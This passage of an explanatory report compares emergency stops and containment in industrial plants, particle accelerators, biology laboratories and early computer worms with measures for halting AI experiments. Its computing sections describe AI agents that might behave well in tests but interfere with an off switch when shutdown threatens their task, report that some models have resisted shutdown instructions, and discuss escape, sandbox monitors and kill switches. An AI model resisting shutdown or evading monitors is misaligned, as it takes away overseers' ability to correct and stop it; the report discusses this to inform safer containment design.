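If β is 10%, the first term is about 0.008% and the second about 0.088%. The total PFD is 0.096%, about one-ninth that of a single channel but more than nine times that of two independent channels. Adding any number of identical channels would reduce only the first term, so the PFD would stay above 0.088%.

Using a different technology in the second channel reduces the larger term. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of a programmable shutdown system that divides the risk by about 3,300. Two of these systems can't be assumed to divide it by ten million, because a mistake in their shared specification could defeat both. A simple relay circuit that divides the risk by only 130 may be a better second channel, because it has little in common with the first. Together they would in theory divide the risk by about 430,000, though some common causes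 of failure would remain. The guidance does not allow a claimed PFD below 10⁻⁵ for any single safety function, even if the calculation gives a lower figure.

### Machines that remain dangerous after they stop

In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods drop, absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction and end it within seconds. This stop is fail-safe, but the reactor remains dangerous because the products of earlier fission keep decaying and releasing heat, at first about 6% or 7% of full power and still around half a percent a day later. A reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts still produces roughly 200 megawatts immediately after shutdown and 15 the next day, which is enough to melt the fuel without cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck. The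 tsunami then disabled the power supply for their cooling, and all three cores melted.

Cutting the power would be a dangerous way to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Magnets keep two beams of protons on course as they travel in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring. Wenninger's *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* gives the energy of one beam at full design strength as 360 megajoules, equivalent to 80 kilograms of explosives. If the magnets lost their field while a beam was circulating, the beam would hit the machine.

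The operators therefore have to send the beam somewhere that can absorb it. About 4,000 monitors detect particles straying from the beam. They and many other systems can request a stop. The request travels around the ring in both directions, so it arrives by the shorter route. The dump system then waits for a three-microsecond gap in the beam. Fifteen fast magnets switch on during the gap and deflect the beam out of the ring. Further magnets sweep it in a spiral across a carbon block at the end of a tunnel about 700 metres long. Without the sweep, the beam could drill several metres into the block. The whole sequence takes at most about 270 microseconds, or three turns of the ring. *Design and behaviour of the Large Hadron Collider external beam dumps* (2021) describes blocks that can take 539 megajoules at a time.

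An empty ring can still be dangerous, because each of the eight magnet sections stores about a gigajoule. In September 2008, with no beam involved, a bad electrical joint released around 600 megajoules. The accident damaged about 700 metres of the accelerator, and CERN had to repair or replace 53 magnets.

CERN has also prepared for a failure of the beam dump itself, even though *Safe Disposal of the LHC Beam Without Beam Dump* (Valette, Lindstrom and colleagues) puts the failure rate of the core protection systems at about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than one failure per thousand years. The fallback uses electrical noise to widen the beam gradually, so that blocks close to its edge scrape it away. In tests, this removed the beam at a rate that would leave about 37% after 30 minutes. The largest test used about a quarter of the bunches in a full beam and deposited roughly 25 kilowatts in the blocks.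 A full beam would initially deposit about 200 kilowatts, twice the limit accepted for continuous losses, so the tests support the method but don't show that it works at full strength. The fallback is also millions of times slower than the dump and helps only if nothing else goes wrong in the meantime.

### What an operator's instructions contain

The one-page *NLCTA Emergency Shutdown Procedure* has nine steps for shutting down a small test accelerator at SLAC, a US national laboratory in California. The operator goes to a numbered panel in Building 128 and turns the key marked "Stopper Enable" to "Disable". Blue lights on the panel should then change to green, which confirms that the high-voltage power supply is off.

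If they stay blue, the operator goes to the east entrance of another building, opens a wooden door and presses a red button just inside on the left to trip the electrical substation. After using either control, the operator immediately contacts the building manager, the engineering operator and the operations manager.

The operator doesn't have to diagnose the fault, and a frightened person can see from the page which door to open and which colour to look for. However, the page doesn't specify how long to wait for the green lights or how to confirm that the red button has worked. The contact list hangs in Building 128, so someone who has just used the backup may have to walk back to find out whom to call.

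### False trips and dead switches

A stop that works too readily is expensive too. A refinery loses production with every false trip, and staff who have seen many may start to distrust the system or switch it off. If either of two channels can stop the process, a fault in either can also stop it needlessly. Requiring both to agree prevents this, but then a single dead channel blocks a real stop. Many plants compromise with three channels, any two of which can act. With the failure rate, yearly test and 10% share of common causes used above, the formulas from the 61508 Association give these results:

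| Arrangement | Stop fails on demand | Can one faulty channel cause a false trip? |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.88% | Yes |
| Two channels, either can act | 0.10% | Yes |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1.75% | No |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.11% | No |

The third channel thus removes most false trips at almost no cost in safety, though the plant has to buy and maintain it.

In 2012, LHC operators ended only about a third of high-intensity runs themselves, and the protection system ended the rest. Wenninger attributes 14% of that year's beam dumps to faults in the protection system, most of them in electronics exposed to radiation. The beams collided for an average of six hours per run, though eight to 12 hours would have been best for research. CERN accepted the shorter runs, and no beam loss damaged any component in those years.

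Regular testing is the main defence against undetected failures. Testing the same valve monthly instead of yearly would reduce its PFD from 0.88% to 0.07%, while testing it every three years would raise the PFD to 2.6%. These figures assume that each test finds every fault. A yearly test might find only 90% of them because staff check the signal but never close the valve completely. If the rest stay hidden until the plant replaces the valve after ten years, the PFD is about 1.7%, nearly double the original 0.88%.

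Tests can also leave a stop disabled, because technicians often bypass it to keep the plant running during the test and may forget to reconnect it. The Bureau of Indian Standards suggests keys, passwords and alarms to control these bypasses. CERN went further at the LHC, where staff could bypass certain protections only while the beam was too weak to damage the machine. The bypasses automatically stopped working when the beam became stronger.

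CERN also tested the LHC's beam-loss monitors for dead channels about once a day, and treated each beam dump as a test of the dump system. Software checked the recorded signals after each dump, and if the check failed, nobody could restart the beam until an expert had investigated. CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026) reports that the beams last circulated on 27 June 2026. CERN is now upgrading the machine.

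### What carries over to computing

Much of this practice would work for computers. An engineer could replace a cancel command with a permit that expires unless a separate machine renews it, perhaps once a minute, so that a broken connection would stop the program. Computing centres often relaunch failed jobs automatically, but they could follow the Bureau of Indian Standards' recommendation that a process normally restart only after an operator takes a manual action. AI companies could also adopt two measures used at the LHC. Its controls accepted a change to a critical safety setting only with an authorised expert's digital signature, and each beam dump preserved the most recent measurements for investigators.

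The risk of common-cause failure is a reason not to use one copy of an AI model to monitor another. An input that misleads the first copy may well mislead the second, just as the same dirt may jam two identical valves. A simple timer or a limit on network traffic is a cruder monitor but shares fewer weaknesses with the model.

Industrial failure rates carry over less well to AI agents, which, unlike valves, could copy themselves or adapt. The formula for PFD assumes that the stop is as likely to work in an emergency as in a test. But an AI agent might leave its off switch alone during tests and interfere with it when a real shutdown threatened its task. Some current models have acted against shutdown instructions. A second shutdown attempt may be less likely to succeed if the agent has learned from the first. Nobody can yet calculate a process safety time for an AI agent as confidently as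 engineers can calculate how fast pressure rises in a vessel.

Two valves on one pipe make a plant safer because either can close it, but if a program has been copied to 20 data centres, the operators need all 20 stops to work. If each stop has a PFD of 0.88% and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 16%. Feldgoise and colleagues similarly expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its deploying company's knowledge may require several kill switches, possibly controlled by different organisations.

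There is also less evidence about how reliably computational experiments can be stopped. Valve manufacturers can draw on years of records from thousands of similar plants. A company without such records would need about 300 successful tests in a row to be 95% confident that its stop fails less than 1% of the times it is needed. If the stop depends on the model's cooperation, the company would have to start counting again with every new model, but tests of a switch that no model can reach or influence would still count.

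## Isolation and stop rules in biology and physics laboratories

Closing a valve can end a chemical hazard, but a virus left in the dish can still infect people after a microbiologist stops an experiment. Biology laboratories therefore rely mainly on isolation, which staff put in place before work begins. AI developers face a similar problem, because a dangerous model's weights remain on disk after the run is halted.

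### The four biosafety levels

The standard American biosafety manual is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the CDC publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It describes four biosafety levels (BSL), each of which adds requirements to those of the level below.

| Level | Typical microbe | Practices | Barriers | Airflow | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
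| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Washing hands, no eating or drinking | Open bench, a door and a sink | No special requirement | Staff decontaminate cultures before disposal |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Training with pathogens, restricted entry | Safety cabinet for work that may cause splashes or airborne droplets | No special requirement for the room | A steam steriliser or similar equipment must be available |
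| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | All open work with the microbe takes place in a cabinet | Two self-closing doors in a row, sealed surfaces | Air flows into the laboratory from the corridor and does not recirculate | Staff decontaminate all waste, preferably inside the laboratory |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit | Sealed glove boxes, or full-body suits with their own air supply | Exhaust air passes through two fine filters in a row | A treatment plant sterilises liquid waste, including water from sinks and floor drains |

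At biosafety level 3, fans keep the air pressure in the laboratory lower than in the corridor, so air leaks in through any gap instead of out. As a fail-safe, the airflow must not reverse if a fan fails.

The trade magazine Lab Manager stresses that staff should choose a biosafety level based on a risk assessment of the particular work, not on the microbe alone, because the volume, concentration and procedure also matter. For example, a technician can test a blood sample containing HIV at level 2, but producing the virus in industrial volumes requires level 3.

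The assessment has to come first because accidents happen quickly. If a tube of tuberculosis bacteria breaks in a centrifuge, droplets can spread through the room within seconds, too fast for anyone to install a second door or reverse the ventilation. The person inside can only hold their breath, leave and close the door, which works only if the builders got the airflow right.

### What the same rules require of computers

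*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) is meant to help researchers build reliable *sandboxes*, which are restricted environments for running a program that might misbehave. Most of the requirements for a sandbox have a counterpart in a biology laboratory.

A separate network isolates a computational experiment much as a separate air supply isolates a laboratory. The strictest form is an *air gap*, in which the computers have no connection to any outside network. A less strict arrangement blocks outgoing traffic unless someone has approved it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, Fortune (2026) reports. Blocking by default is safer because forgetting to request a connection causes a delay, while forgetting to close one could mean losing control of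 the experiment.

Limiting a program's credentials is the computing equivalent of restricting entry to a laboratory. A program under test should have only the passwords and access keys required for its task. The keys should expire when the test ends and should not give access to anything outside it.

Biologists let supplies into a high-level laboratory fairly freely but sterilise whatever leaves. Computer engineers can do something similar with a *data diode*, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. The program receives its inputs through the diode, and somebody reviews its results before they leave by a separate route. This review is weaker than a steam steriliser, which kills every known microbe whether or not the operator recognises it, because a reviewer may fail to recognise a harmful file.

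A test of hacking ability should target only machines that the testers built for it. If a target belongs to a real company, one mistake in the isolation can harm outsiders, as happened in several misconfigured AI tests in 2026.

Staged release means relaxing the limits one at a time. A team might first run a harmless program to check that the sandbox blocks what it should, then a weak model, then the model of interest without tools, and only later let a small group of outside testers use it. The stages add protection only if someone can refuse to go further at each one.

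Developers also monitor models inside the sandbox. According to Fortune, Anthropic has built a system that scans a model's actions, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes sandboxing and other measures that block an action from monitoring that examines behaviour afterwards. Later monitoring can improve the next experiment, but it comes too late to protect anyone from an action that takes seconds.

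### Why a sealed quantum processor may still be online

A superconducting quantum processor sits in a vacuum inside a refrigerator, behind layers of metal that block heat, stray radio waves and magnetic fields. This isolation protects the qubits from interference but does nothing to contain harm from the computation.

Factories that make computer chips also control air pressure, keeping it higher in their clean rooms than outside so that air flows out and carries dust away from the chips. A biosafety laboratory needs lower pressure than its surroundings, so that air flows in. A clean room would be unsafe for handling a dangerous virus, despite its filtered air, because the outward flow would carry the virus into the corridor.

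The weak point in a quantum installation is the conventional computer that turns programs into pulses and collects the results. On a cloud service, this computer or one connected to it receives jobs over the internet. Programs on Quantinuum's Helios can also call an outside server during a run. An operator who wants to isolate a quantum computation therefore has to apply the requirements for conventional computing to the control computers and to any machine that shares their network or credentials, and cannot count the refrigerator as part of the isolation.

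An isolated installation could still run most programs, since staff can carry in the gate list and review the measured results before releasing them. Blind quantum computing would not work, because the client has to send instructions throughout the run. Hybrid algorithms would work only if their classical part also ran inside the isolated network.

### Safety levels for AI models

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASL) "loosely" on the biosafety manual's levels. ASL-1 covers systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as one that gives information about biological weapons too unreliably to be useful. ASL-3 covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act autonomously at a low level. OpenAI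 and Google DeepMind later wrote policies that also tie safeguards to a model's abilities, though they did not copy the numbered levels.

Each ASL has deployment measures, which govern how people use a model, and containment measures, which address the risks of merely having one, such as someone stealing the weights or the model escaping while staff are using it. At ASL-3, security had to make it unlikely that criminals and other attackers without state backing could steal the weights.

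A biologist who orders Ebola virus knows in advance that it requires biosafety level 4, but an AI developer finds out what a model can do only by training and testing it, so the required level may rise during the run. The closest biological equivalent is gain-of-function research, where the experiment may make the pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic's original approach was to test for warning signs during training and to pause before the model's abilities outgrew the containment measures. It also promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

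The strictness of each level depends on the requirements the company writes for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's containment measures at 40%. The policy set detailed requirements for ASL-2 in six categories but described ASL-3 mostly through broad outcomes and examples, even though ASL-3 applied to the company's newest models. Compliance with such a policy is hard to inspect, as it would be if a biosafety manual required "good airflow" without giving its direction.

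The promise to pause has also weakened. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped this commitment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* explains that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic attributed the change to the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. One company's pause may well achieve little when its rivals carry on, but no biosafety committee would let a laboratory handle Ebola on an open bench because another laboratory was doing so.

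The new version requires Anthropic to publish a safety roadmap and risk reports that outsiders review. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads it as a plan of action that the company can change at any time, though he notes that the ASL-3 safeguards should continue to apply to its models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its misuse filters, almost three months ahead of its target.

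One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI speeding up AI research so much that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the policy, meeting the threshold leads to closer recording of AI development work, searches for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and more reports, but it does not automatically stop anything.

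Anthropic then announced on 30 November that it had postponed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that smaller research runs will continue and that the company may extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress.

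Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help develop its successors, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. The wait resembles quarantine, in which doctors isolate a traveller long enough for any infection to show. Doctors can base the length on a disease's known incubation period, but nobody has a comparable figure for an AI model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

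### Who can stop an experiment

In many laboratories, even the most junior worker can stop work. A US Department of Energy rule gives this right to workers at the department's contractor sites, which include most of the national laboratories. They may stop work when they discover that people face imminent danger or another serious hazard, provided they use the right responsibly. They do not have to identify the cause first, and the rule protects them from retaliation.

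A *stop-work authority* lets the person who is likely to notice a problem first decide to stop the work. In computing, the job owner's colleagues would also need a control they can use. Pasqal's cancel command works only for the job's owner.

US institutions that receive NIH money for work with recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have joined from different sources) must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom have no other connection with the institution. Some experiments cannot begin until the committee approves them. The committee can also withdraw its approval, but its members must first learn of the problem and meet, so it cannot replace a person who can act within a minute.

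Funders can stop projects at many institutions at once by withholding money, but they cannot stop work that others pay for, and a laboratory may keep its samples after losing its grant. Regulators can also restrict privately funded laboratories if the law covers the material. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before it possesses *select agents*, which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. The government can suspend the registration.

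### The recombinant-DNA moratorium, 1974–75

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Some worried about what the new organisms might do. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses into DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

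The letter had no legal force, but scientists largely observed it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched the estimated risk, and that scientists should not yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. NIH turned their recommendations into binding conditions for its grants in June 1976.

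The conference also recommended *biological containment*, which means using bacteria and carrier DNA that survive poorly outside the laboratory. If a flask breaks, the weakened organism should die on its own. The computing equivalent would be a model that runs only on particular machines with a key that expires, so that a stolen copy is useless. This lock would be easier to trust if the model could not change it.

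The Asilomar conference influenced the biosafety levels that AI companies later borrowed. The fourth edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* notes that its four levels parallel those in NIH's recombinant-DNA guidelines.

The moratorium worked in unusually favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and a delay of some months did them little harm. A company that has spent billions of dollars on computers is in a different position. The biologists also stopped before anyone had done the most worrying experiments, so nobody had to recall an organism that had already left the laboratory.

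### The pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014–17

The second halt came from the funder. In 2014 CDC laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird-flu samples, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. On 17 October, the White House paused new federal funding for research that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. It asked everyone already doing such research, with or without federal money, to stop voluntarily.

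The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. A general halt can thus stop work that officials consider safe or necessary, such as developing a vaccine. On 19 December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and its parent department introduced a case-by-case review of proposals that might create a potential pandemic pathogen.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready, and to end such funding in countries of concern such as China and Iran. He gave the White House science office 120 days to write the policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. Trump also asked for a plan to deal with research that receives no federal money. For that research, the earlier pause had been only a request.

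### The suspension at USAMRIID, 2019

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies dangerous pathogens, including Ebola virus. In May 2018 a flood damaged the steam plant that sterilised wastewater from its high-containment laboratories. The institute replaced the plant with a chemical system and had to change its procedures.

In 2019 CDC inspectors found problems with the new system and with how staff followed the rules. In July CDC ordered the institute to stop research on select agents and suspended its registration. The army reported no infections and no escape of agents. CDC allowed limited work again in November and full operation in the spring of 2020.

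CDC stopped the research because one part of the isolation, the waste treatment, no longer met the standard, even though nothing had gone wrong in an experiment. An AI company could adopt the same rule and halt every run in a sandbox when engineers find that its network filter is faulty, without waiting for a model to exploit the fault. The order came late, however, more than a year after the flood. The pathogens stayed in the institute's freezers during the suspension, so guards, locks and cold storage had to keep working.

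### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

Opponents also went to court to try to prevent an experiment at the LHC, whose beam dump can empty the ring within three turns. Some feared that the collisions would create a microscopic black hole that would grow inside the Earth. Others feared *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert ordinary atoms into more strangelets.

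In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued CERN and several US agencies in Hawaii. CERN's collider circulated its first beam on 10 September, while the case was open. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the claims against the agencies on 26 September in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). According to the law article *The Black Hole Case* (2009), she dismissed them on jurisdictional grounds but acknowledged that scientists disagreed about the collider's possible consequences.

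The Ninth Circuit ended the appeal on 24 August 2010 with its ruling in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The judges held that Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and therefore had no standing to sue, according to Symmetry (2010), a particle-physics magazine. They added that the United States was only an observer at CERN and did not control it. Wagner had complained that the government had not written an environmental impact statement, but the judges did not accept that this omission could cause the destruction of the Earth. CERN had never been properly served, so a ruling for Wagner would not have stopped the collider.

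European plaintiffs also failed. A Swiss court dismissed a case in 2008 because a treaty gives CERN immunity there. In Germany, a plaintiff tried to make the government use its CERN membership to stop the LHC from running at full power, and the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in 2010. No court ruled on the physics after hearing evidence from both sides. Only the LHC's operators, CERN's management and the member states that paid for it could have stopped it, and all of them wanted it to run.

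### When the argument is less certain than the number

Physicists had studied the risk and found it negligible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how much comfort such a finding should give. A report that calculates a tiny probability of disaster assumes that its own argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster, *A* the case in which the argument is sound, and ¬*A* the case in which it has a flaw. The probability of disaster is then

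P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) × P(¬*A*),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The report supplies only P(*X* | *A*).

Suppose the report estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The risk from a flawed argument is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, while the risk if the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

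A smaller probability in the report would hardly lower the reader's total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists have published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Michelangelo Mangano of CERN mentioned one of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Even with that figure, the total would still be one in a million if the reader's other two guesses stayed the same.

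Flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine a safety analysis for RHIC, an earlier American collider. The analysis has about 30 steps and put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

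RHIC's safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for the effect and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Their result supports half of the argument in *Probing the Improbable*, since experts had overlooked a serious gap, although filling it did not reveal a larger danger.

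The weakest part of the calculation is P(*X* | ¬*A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Most errors in a safety report don't make the world more dangerous, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has a good estimate of this term for the LHC. The formula therefore implies that the collider's defenders needed to show the risk would be small even if their theories were wrong, but it does not establish that the collider was unsafe.

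### The physicists' reply from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays, mostly atomic nuclei from space, constantly strike the Earth and other bodies, some in collisions with more energy than the LHC can produce. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) estimates that ten years of LHC operation would produce 10¹⁷ proton collisions. Over four billion years, the Earth has undergone about 600,000 times as many collisions at higher energies, and the Sun about seven billion times as many. If such collisions made something that destroyed planets or stars, it should have destroyed the Sun long ago. This reasoning does not depend on any theory of black holes, so it bears directly on the term that the formula left open.

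Critics replied that the products of LHC collisions would behave differently from those of cosmic-ray collisions. When a cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary atom, whatever the collision creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light, so an uncharged black hole might pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so a black hole could emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

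In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined whether microscopic black holes made in a particle collider could endanger the Earth. They noted that several theories predict such black holes would decay immediately. If those theories are wrong, the black holes would probably carry an electric charge, and the Earth would already have captured charged ones made by cosmic rays and survived. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's natural lifetime or quickly destroy white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop them. Astronomers see white dwarfs that are billions of years old, which is evidence against the second possibility. Neutron stars, which are denser still, support the same conclusion unless two unlikely assumptions about cosmic rays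 both hold.

A second safety argument, like a second shutdown channel, helps most when it shares few weaknesses with the first. The argument from the age of white dwarfs depends little on theories of black-hole decay, so one mistake is unlikely to defeat both arguments. The white-dwarf argument also largely avoids the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found, because people on Earth could notice if white dwarfs elsewhere were missing. Ord and colleagues praise this layered approach, but they think the LHC's safety report should not be the final word and recommend that a separate team try to find faults in it.

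*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) still assumes that special relativity holds when it compares the collider with cosmic rays, but notes that laboratory tests have confirmed the theory accurately at similar speeds. The evidence also has to be rechecked for more powerful machines. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) recalculated the production and capture of black holes for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy.

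Developers of AI agents and large quantum computers have no such natural record. Nothing in nature has run a capable AI agent on a computer network billions of times, so the evidence for its safety has to come from theory and tests, and the tests themselves need isolation.

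## Cases in which running programs got out of control

Programs have escaped their operators' control since the first computer networks. Published accounts of these cases record how long the steps of an emergency halt took, which planners otherwise have to estimate. They also show that the people who noticed a problem often could not stop it themselves.

### The Xerox PARC worms

In the early 1970s, a demonstration program called Creeper moved from computer to computer across the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. A later version also copied itself, and a companion program called Reaper searched the network for copies of Creeper and logged them out. Shoch and Hupp (1982) recount this history in *The "Worm" Programs* before describing their own experiments at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and many were idle at night.

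A worm at PARC was one computation spread over several idle machines. Each machine ran a *segment*, and the segments regularly sent each other status messages. If a segment stopped sending them, the others found an idle machine and copied the program to it. One worm ran an alarm clock that telephoned its users, and another tested the network by having up to 120 machines exchange messages in pairs. A worm could not take over a machine that was running something else, and Shoch and Hupp left out the software for writing to a local disk, so users' files were safe.

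One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to exercise its control mechanism. The next morning they found dozens of machines crashed. When somebody restarted a machine, the worm soon loaded itself again and caused another crash. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the worm had become corrupted on its way between machines. New segments then failed as they started, and the surviving segments kept trying to replace them. Nobody could tell which machines still held working segments, and some of the machines were in locked rooms.

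Detection took up to a whole night because nobody was watching, but stopping the worm was much easier. Shoch and Hupp had built an emergency stop into every worm because of what they call "an ill-formed but very real concern". A separate control program sent a special packet over the network that made every running segment stop, whatever it was doing. This ended all worm activity, but about 100 crashed machines remained around the building, and somebody had to restart each one in person.

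The stop packet worked only on segments that could still receive it and act on it, so an industrial engineer would class it as "energise to trip". It also needed an intact network. Shoch and Hupp describe a two-segment worm whose segments lose contact when the device joining two halves of the network is disconnected. Each segment then starts a replacement for the other, which leaves two worms of two segments each. A stop packet sent during the break would reach only one of them.

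After the incident, Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information. A segment that kept having trouble receiving status reports shut itself down, on the assumption that the fault was its own. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that outgrew a set limit. This corrected the main weakness of the original stop, which was useless until a person arrived in the morning. The watcher also kept a log that helped them diagnose failures later. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble until somebody deliberately stopped them, and one ran for more than a month.

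Even an orderly shutdown needed planning. When a large network test ended, 120 machines would all try to reload their usual program from the same server, which could not handle the load. Shoch and Hupp had each machine wait a random interval before reloading.

### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm to demonstrate the weak security of computer networks. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he meant it to spread widely while using so little computing time that nobody noticed. Before copying itself onto a machine, the worm checked whether the machine already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would block the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He also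 counted on operators to shut down their machines every week or two, which would remove any copies.

Morris underestimated how often the worm would try to infect machines that already had a copy. About one such attempt in seven added another copy, so a machine that received one attempt a day would gain about one extra copy a week, and the next shutdown would clear it. At one attempt a minute, a machine would gain about 200 copies a day. The new copies also tried to infect other machines, which sped up the process. Many machines slowed to a standstill or crashed.

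*With Microscope and Tweezers*, a chronology written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), traces the worm's spread in Eastern Standard Time. Morris tested or launched it at 5:02 p.m. on Wednesday 2 November. It had infected machines at Stanford University by 9 p.m. and at Berkeley by 11 p.m. Some time after 10 p.m., Pascal Chesnais and others at MIT's Media Lab noticed strange processes, took them for a faulty local program and killed them. Everything then looked normal, so they went out for dinner. They later realised that a virus was arriving by email, and the laboratory's connection to the campus network first went down at 11:40 p.m. People there took about five hours to notice the worm and perhaps another hour and a half to recognise it.

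Nobody could stop the worm everywhere. Morris had made it hard for other programmers to kill and had no command to shut down its copies, so when he saw how fast it was spreading, he could only ask for help. A friend at Harvard posted an anonymous warning with instructions at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to be useful. The MIT chronology puts the delay at about 26 hours, but the mail header it reproduces shows that MIT received the message about 50 hours after it was sent.

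Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted the first repair at 5:58 a.m., almost 13 hours after the worm's launch. It closed a hole in the mail program. Bostic also suggested renaming the compiler, which the worm needed to build itself on each new machine. But the worm could also get in through a program that provided information about a computer's users. A colleague at Berkeley discovered this around 8 a.m. and reported it in an email that the recipient did not read until the crisis was over. Staff at MIT discovered it independently that evening, and Bostic posted a repair at 10:18 p.m., more than 29 hours after the launch.

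Cleaning a single machine achieved little while its neighbours were infected. Staff at MIT's Statistics Center tried for some time to remove the worm, but their machines kept reinfecting each other. Other organisations cut themselves off. The Defense Communications Agency closed the links between the military and research networks at 11:30 a.m. on Thursday and kept them closed for almost a day. Isolation also blocked the email that carried the repairs. Chesnais told Media Lab users that outside mail would stay off until someone found a cure and could explain it to everyone "without using email".

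Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* reports that the worm infected thousands of machines and caused disruption for many days. The often-repeated figure of 6,000 comes from a guess. MIT staff told a television crew that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 computers were infected, and reporters applied the same percentage to the 60,000 computers then on the internet.

Dealing with the worm cost from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. Within weeks of the outbreak, the US defence research agency DARPA set up a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which gave sites a central place to report attacks and get advice.

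### Knight Capital

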